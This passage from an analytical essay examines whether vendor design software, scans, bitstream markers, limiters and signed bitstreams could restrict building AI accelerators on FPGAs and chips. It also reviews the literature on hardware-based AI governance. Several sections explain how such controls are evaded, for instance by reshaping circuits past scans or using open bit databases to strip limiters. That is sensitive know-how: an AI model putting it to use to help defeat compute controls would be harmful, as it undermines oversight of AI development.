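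Some old copies stay useful longer than others. A bit database describes wiring that is fixed in silicon, so a complete one stays correct for as long as anyone uses the chip. A copy of OpenROAD falls behind as factories introduce new processes, unless someone keeps developing it. Legal limits could therefore slow open tools for future manufactured chips more than they affect FPGA families that outsiders have already documented. Documenting a new family such as Versal would still require the vendor's program. AMD changed its Vivado licensing in 2026, and It's FOSS reports that a moderator on AMD's support forum advised users who didn't want to pay to stay on version 2025.2. Volunteers who need newer versions for their experiments may now have to pay for them, although the change wasn't aimed at documentation projects.

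## Which rules could vendor software enforce, and which survive open tools?

A government that cannot stop people from publishing open tools could still require vendors to build rules into their own software. A vendor could refuse licences to named users, verify every customer's identity, scan designs for forbidden functions, put a marker or limiter into every output, or log what users do and report it. Versions of all five already exist for commercial or security reasons, and they give some idea of how such rules fail.

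### Refusing customers and checking who they are

A commercial design program usually checks for a licence file when it starts. The file lists the features the customer has paid for, an expiry date and an identifier for the customer's computer. The vendor signs it digitally so that the customer can't edit it. The vendor can refuse a named user by not issuing the next file. In 2025 this stopped new sales in China within days, but programs with valid licences kept running. A refused user can also look for an unlicensed copy with the check removed.

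Refusing a customer only works if the vendor knows who the customer is, and Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university under an alias show that identification can fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes identity checks for cloud computing, in which a provider asks who owns and runs the customer and what it wants the computers for. A customer that one cloud provider turns away can split its work among others. FPGA users have less choice, because only one company sells the software for each chip, so a refused customer would more likely buy through a reseller or a front company.

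Open tools need no account, so a vendor cannot check their users' identities or refuse them access. Strict checks on vendor software could also push honest customers who dislike the paperwork towards open tools. The vendor's customer list would then be a less complete record of who designs circuits.

### Scanning designs for forbidden functions

Companies that rent out FPGAs have reason to scan customers' designs, because a hostile customer can disrupt shared hardware or spy on its other users. For example, thousands of ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose output never settles, can draw enough current to cause errors in neighbouring circuits. The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes checkers that look for known patterns such as these loops, paths too slow for the clock, and data signals wired to clock inputs. One checker, tested on a Lattice FPGA, detected every known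 circuit of this kind. But an attacker can change the circuit to avoid a known pattern. Amazon's FPGA cloud rejected loops made only of gates, and in 2019 researchers got oscillators past that check by putting a storage element in the loop.

An AI accelerator is much harder to recognise than a ring oscillator. It mostly multiplies inputs by stored weights and adds up the products. A radio receiver does the same with recent samples and stored coefficients when it filters a signal. A scan could flag any design with many multipliers and a lot of memory, but it would also flag designs for radar and video equipment.

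Even a good scan would raise mostly false alarms if forbidden designs are rare. Suppose engineers compile 100,000 designs a year, of which 100 are forbidden accelerators. A scan that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 1,094 alarms, of which only 95 would be for forbidden designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers monitoring running computers recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy. That figure comes from clouds whose users weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who are.

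A designer who wants to evade the scan can build multipliers from lookup tables or divide the accelerator among several chips. If the scan runs on the designer's own offline computer, the designer can keep changing the circuit until it passes, without the vendor learning of the failed attempts. Yosys contains no such scan, and if a future version did, a programmer could delete it from the source code.

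### The banknote detector in image editors

Adobe put a comparable rule into Photoshop in 2003. A group of central banks supplied a detector as closed code, and Photoshop refuses to open an image in which the detector finds a banknote. Older versions of Photoshop still opened the same images, and the free image editor GIMP has no detector. The rule still discourages casual counterfeiting with a home printer. A determined forger can get around it but still has to imitate the paper, the watermark and the security thread.

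Central banks design banknotes, so they can include patterns that software recognises easily, but chip regulators can't make the designer of a forbidden accelerator include such a pattern. A forger also has to keep the image looking like a banknote, whereas a chip designer can rearrange a circuit as long as its outputs stay correct. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a scan for exact copies of particular circuits, such as a stolen memory interface. That might catch careless copying, but it wouldn't stop anyone from designing a new accelerator.

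### Markers, limiters and logs

Vivado already writes the design's name, the software version and the time into the header of a bitstream file. The chip ignores this header, so a user can delete it without affecting the circuit. A marker inside the configuration would be harder to find. A 32-bit licence number would fit in two unused four-input lookup tables. Investigators who found a bitstream in smuggled equipment could then use the number to trace the licence. Many colour laser printers similarly print tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number. The public knew little about the dots until 2005, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded one maker's pattern.

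A limiter would go further and restrict what the circuit can do. Altera's software has long added one to bitstreams for customers who want to try a ready-made circuit block before buying it. The bitstream stops working after a while unless the board stays connected to a computer running the software. A limiter for AI computing could use a 40-bit counter, which would run out after about 73 minutes on a 250 MHz clock. The circuit would then switch off its multipliers until it received a new signed permission. The counter needs 40 flip-flops and a little logic, but checking the signature would take considerably more.

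Xilinx built a usage reporting feature called WebTalk into Vivado. When Vivado wrote a bitstream, WebTalk could send the company statistics such as the chip model and the ready-made blocks in the design, and users of the free edition couldn't turn it off. The statistics didn't include the circuit itself, and a computer without an internet connection sent nothing. A vendor could get a complete log by running its software only on its own servers. But many companies and government laboratories would refuse to send their designs there, and the offline copies already in use would keep working.

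Copies of vendor software from before a rule took effect would add no marker or limiter and send no new reports. Open tools let people avoid the rule in the same way permanently, even if they never had an old copy.

### Why the last step decides

A user who replaces only some of the vendor's software may escape none of these rules.

| Steps done with open tools | What the vendor's program receives | Rules that still apply |
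|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | A netlist | All five, though scanning is harder |
| Synthesis, placement and routing | A finished design without a bitstream | All five, though scanning and adding a limiter are harder |
| Every step, including the bitstream | Nothing | None |

Scanning a design is harder after open synthesis because Yosys can merge all its parts and discard the names the designer gave them. After open placement and routing, the vendor's program could still add a limiter, but it would have to find free flip-flops and wires and redo some of the routing. The user still depends on the vendor's software to write the bitstream, as nextpnr users depend on NanoXplore's Impulse. A vendor that wanted a rule to last would therefore put it in the bitstream writer.

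Even there, a marker or limiter is secure only while the format is secret. Once a bit database exists, a user can build a design entirely in Vivado, including transceivers that the open flow may not support, then clear the marker or disconnect the limiter in the finished file and recalculate the checksum. So users can use a documented format to defeat a limiter on a chip that the open flow supports poorly. This doesn't help a user whom the vendor has refused, since that user has no Vivado bitstream to edit.

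For manufactured chips, the last step that someone can refuse is the factory's acceptance of the layout.

### A student, a firm and a state laboratory

A student with Lattice's $25 iCEstick board can do every step with open tools, so none of the five rules applies. That gap matters little, because the board's chip has only 1,280 lookup tables and no multiplier blocks. If Lattice required identity documents from students, teachers would have one more reason to teach with Yosys and nextpnr instead.

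Suppose a firm has bought used cards with the Kintex-7 480T, and AMD refuses to license Vivado to it. AMD has no say over the cards, and an old copy of Vivado with a valid licence would configure them. Failing that, the firm could try openXC7, which lists the chip. But openXC7 might not be able to run the card's PCI Express link, which could leave the firm with a working accelerator and no fast way to send it data. AMD's refusal would then delay the firm and reduce performance, and might make the cards useless for its purpose.

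A limiter would be less effective than a refusal against this firm, because one engineer with a licensed copy of Vivado could use Project X-Ray's database to remove the limiter from a bitstream, and the edited file would work on every identical card. Neither rule protects much, though, because these chips are so much slower than current AI accelerators.

The state laboratory wants an accelerator at 5 nm, and it can use front companies, stolen copies and domestic suppliers. Open tools would help it mainly in the early stages of design. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design with AI, notes that comparing designs at a high level may only require ranking their costs, whereas preparing one for manufacture requires full sign-off runs. The laboratory could therefore let hundreds of AI agents explore designs with open tools and save its few commercial copies for sign-off. A cap on licences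 would then slow it much less than it does today.

This user would still need a factory, so being refused software would be a separate obstacle only if its own government controlled a suitable factory. Software rules would then matter more to this user than to the student or the firm, but this user also has the most ways to break them.

### Inspecting bitstreams through open formats

People who favour open formats can reply that the same table someone could use to remove a limiter also lets others check that it is there. If only the vendor can read a bitstream, everyone else has to trust the vendor about what the chip does, and rival governments are unlikely to trust an American company on this. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020), for example, describes a way to find hardware Trojans (hidden malicious circuits) in a bitstream, but the method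 would need either the FPGA maker's help or a chip with an open format.

Researchers have already used documented formats to check the vendor's software. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders, 2021) presents methods for detecting a design program that secretly alters a circuit. The methods combine open-source synthesis tools, tools that convert a bitstream back into a netlist, and a commercial equivalence checker, which tests whether two circuits always produce the same outputs. They detected malicious changes in several benchmark circuits.

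Proving that two large circuits are equivalent can take a very long time. *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison* presents a method that compares their structure instead, using Project X-Ray's data. A direct comparison would fail because the vendor's program rearranges the circuit without changing what it does. For example, it may connect signals to different inputs of a lookup table, which changes the table's stored value. The method makes the same changes to the original netlist, then matches the two netlists element by element, so any remaining difference is suspicious. The researchers validated the method by injecting hundreds of modifications into several benchmark designs.

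An inspector could use the same tools to look for a compute limiter, although these studies looked for malicious changes instead. The inspector would convert the bitstream to a netlist, find the counter, and confirm that every multiplier depends on it. Several things could go wrong:

- The netlist may have gaps. *Patching FPGAs* (2024) finds that a netlist recovered with Project X-Ray's data is not entirely complete.
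- The inspector may not be able to read the file. As *SoK* explains, recovering a netlist requires obtaining the bitstream and removing any encryption, as well as knowing the format.
- The owner may load a different bitstream after the inspector leaves, which takes seconds.

Reloading is the most serious of these problems. To solve it, either the chip would have to keep a trustworthy record of what it loads, or the inspector would have to stay in control of the loading. A better bit database would not solve it.

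Screening bitstreams as they load is becoming practical. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a system that counts how often each byte value occurs in a bitstream and uses machine learning to judge whether the bitstream contains a malicious circuit. Collecting these counts caused most of the delay, and in preliminary results, moving that step into the FPGA's own logic cut the delay from seconds to milliseconds. The method doesn't need a bit database, but byte counts could hardly prove that a limiter is present and connected to every multiplier.

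Inspectors can sometimes check a bitstream without an open format. The maker of PV-Bit, a commercial program, says in *User-driven verification of FPGA bitstreams* that customers can use it to compare a bitstream with its netlist without reverse-engineering the format or the vendor's circuits. A vendor might prefer this to publishing the format, but inspectors would then have to trust PV-Bit.

Anyone who can inspect a design can usually also copy it. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* raises this objection to checks by cloud providers, who could reverse-engineer the designs that customers submit. An owner who has agreed to an inspection might accept this risk. But if the owner hasn't agreed, an open format helps them more than it helps the inspector, because they can use it to remove the limiter without having to show anyone the result.

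### What the governance literature says about design software

Proposals for governing AI through hardware focus on AI accelerators and rarely address the software used to design them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is typical. It proposes a security module on each data-centre AI chip that would stop the chip from working without an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The summary compares this to the product licences that unlock proprietary software, but it doesn't mention design software or FPGAs.

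RAND, an American policy research organisation, has examined a related idea, in which a licence could cap the operations and memory accesses that Nvidia's H100 chips already count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the cheapest form of on-chip metering but the weakest against a determined opponent, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

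The focus on AI chips is deliberate. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would affect few other users. They cite TSMC, Nvidia and the chip-manufacturing equipment maker ASML as examples of concentration in the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) excludes even consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

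*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is an exception, because it includes advanced design software in the top tier of goods that governments should control and track. Others may pay design software less attention because its market is the least concentrated of the chip-making steps compared in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains. On a common concentration index where 10,000 is a monopoly, design tools score 2,030 and the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators scores 4,174. Software is also easier to copy than memory, a difference the index doesn't measure.

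In this literature, FPGAs appear as equipment for inspectors. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a small "guarantee processor" to each AI accelerator, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. The processor would check whether the accelerator follows agreed rules. They suggest running some or all of this logic on FPGAs because the public can audit the configuration and the chip's regular structure makes physical changes easier to spot. Inspectors could also switch between configurations that do the same job, so that someone who had hidden a circuit in the silicon couldn't predict which parts of the chip would do what.

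This proposal gives governance researchers their own reason to want documented bitstream formats. Auditors can read the published source code of the guarantee logic, but the FPGA runs a bitstream compiled from that code. Unless auditors can read the bitstream or rebuild it with tools they trust, they have to assume the FPGA maker's software translated the code faithfully.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would sit between a data centre and the internet and record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data passing through. An auditor could later ask the operator to produce the data behind a fingerprint. Both sides could watch the device's signals through passive optical splitters, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect the FPGAs and other parts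 for a demonstration to cost less than the engineers' time, but nobody has yet tested the complete design.

The design stage does concern researchers who worry about sabotage. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine ways to tamper with a chip from design through manufacture and conclude that no single check gives enough protection. But they ask whether a buyer can trust a finished chip, not who should be allowed to design one.

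### Controls that do not depend on design software

An FPGA can enforce a rule itself if it accepts only signed bitstreams. Some newer families can already do this, but the buyer normally chooses the key and uses it to keep intruders from replacing the design. A government could instead require the maker to hold the key. Every bitstream would then need the maker's approval, whichever tools produced it, and a published format would no longer let users remove a limiter. To protect trade secrets, the maker could sign a short fingerprint of each file without seeing the design, but it could then check only who the customer was, not what the circuit did.

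This control would have to be built into new chips, so it would not cover the firm's used Kintex-7 cards. It would also have to withstand attackers with physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe how a well-timed disturbance to the supply voltage can make an unprotected device accept firmware with an invalid signature. Older protections are even weaker. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) reports a full break of the bitstream encryption on Xilinx's 7-series.

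A cloud provider that rents out FPGAs owns the chips and decides what to load onto them, so it can refuse a customer or scan a design even if the customer used only open tools. *MaliGNNoma* (2024) proposes scanning the netlist during the provider's existing design checks, and argues that a scan should point to the suspicious part of the circuit so that the provider can justify a rejection. Telling an AI accelerator from a radio filter would be no easier here, but the provider would also know who the customer was, how many chips they rented and for how long.

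A factory can also refuse a layout, whatever software drew it. Governments most often control the sale of finished chips, and those controls work regardless of design tools too. A maker can refuse to sell a customer a new FPGA, but it can't stop someone else from reselling an FPGA card to that customer.
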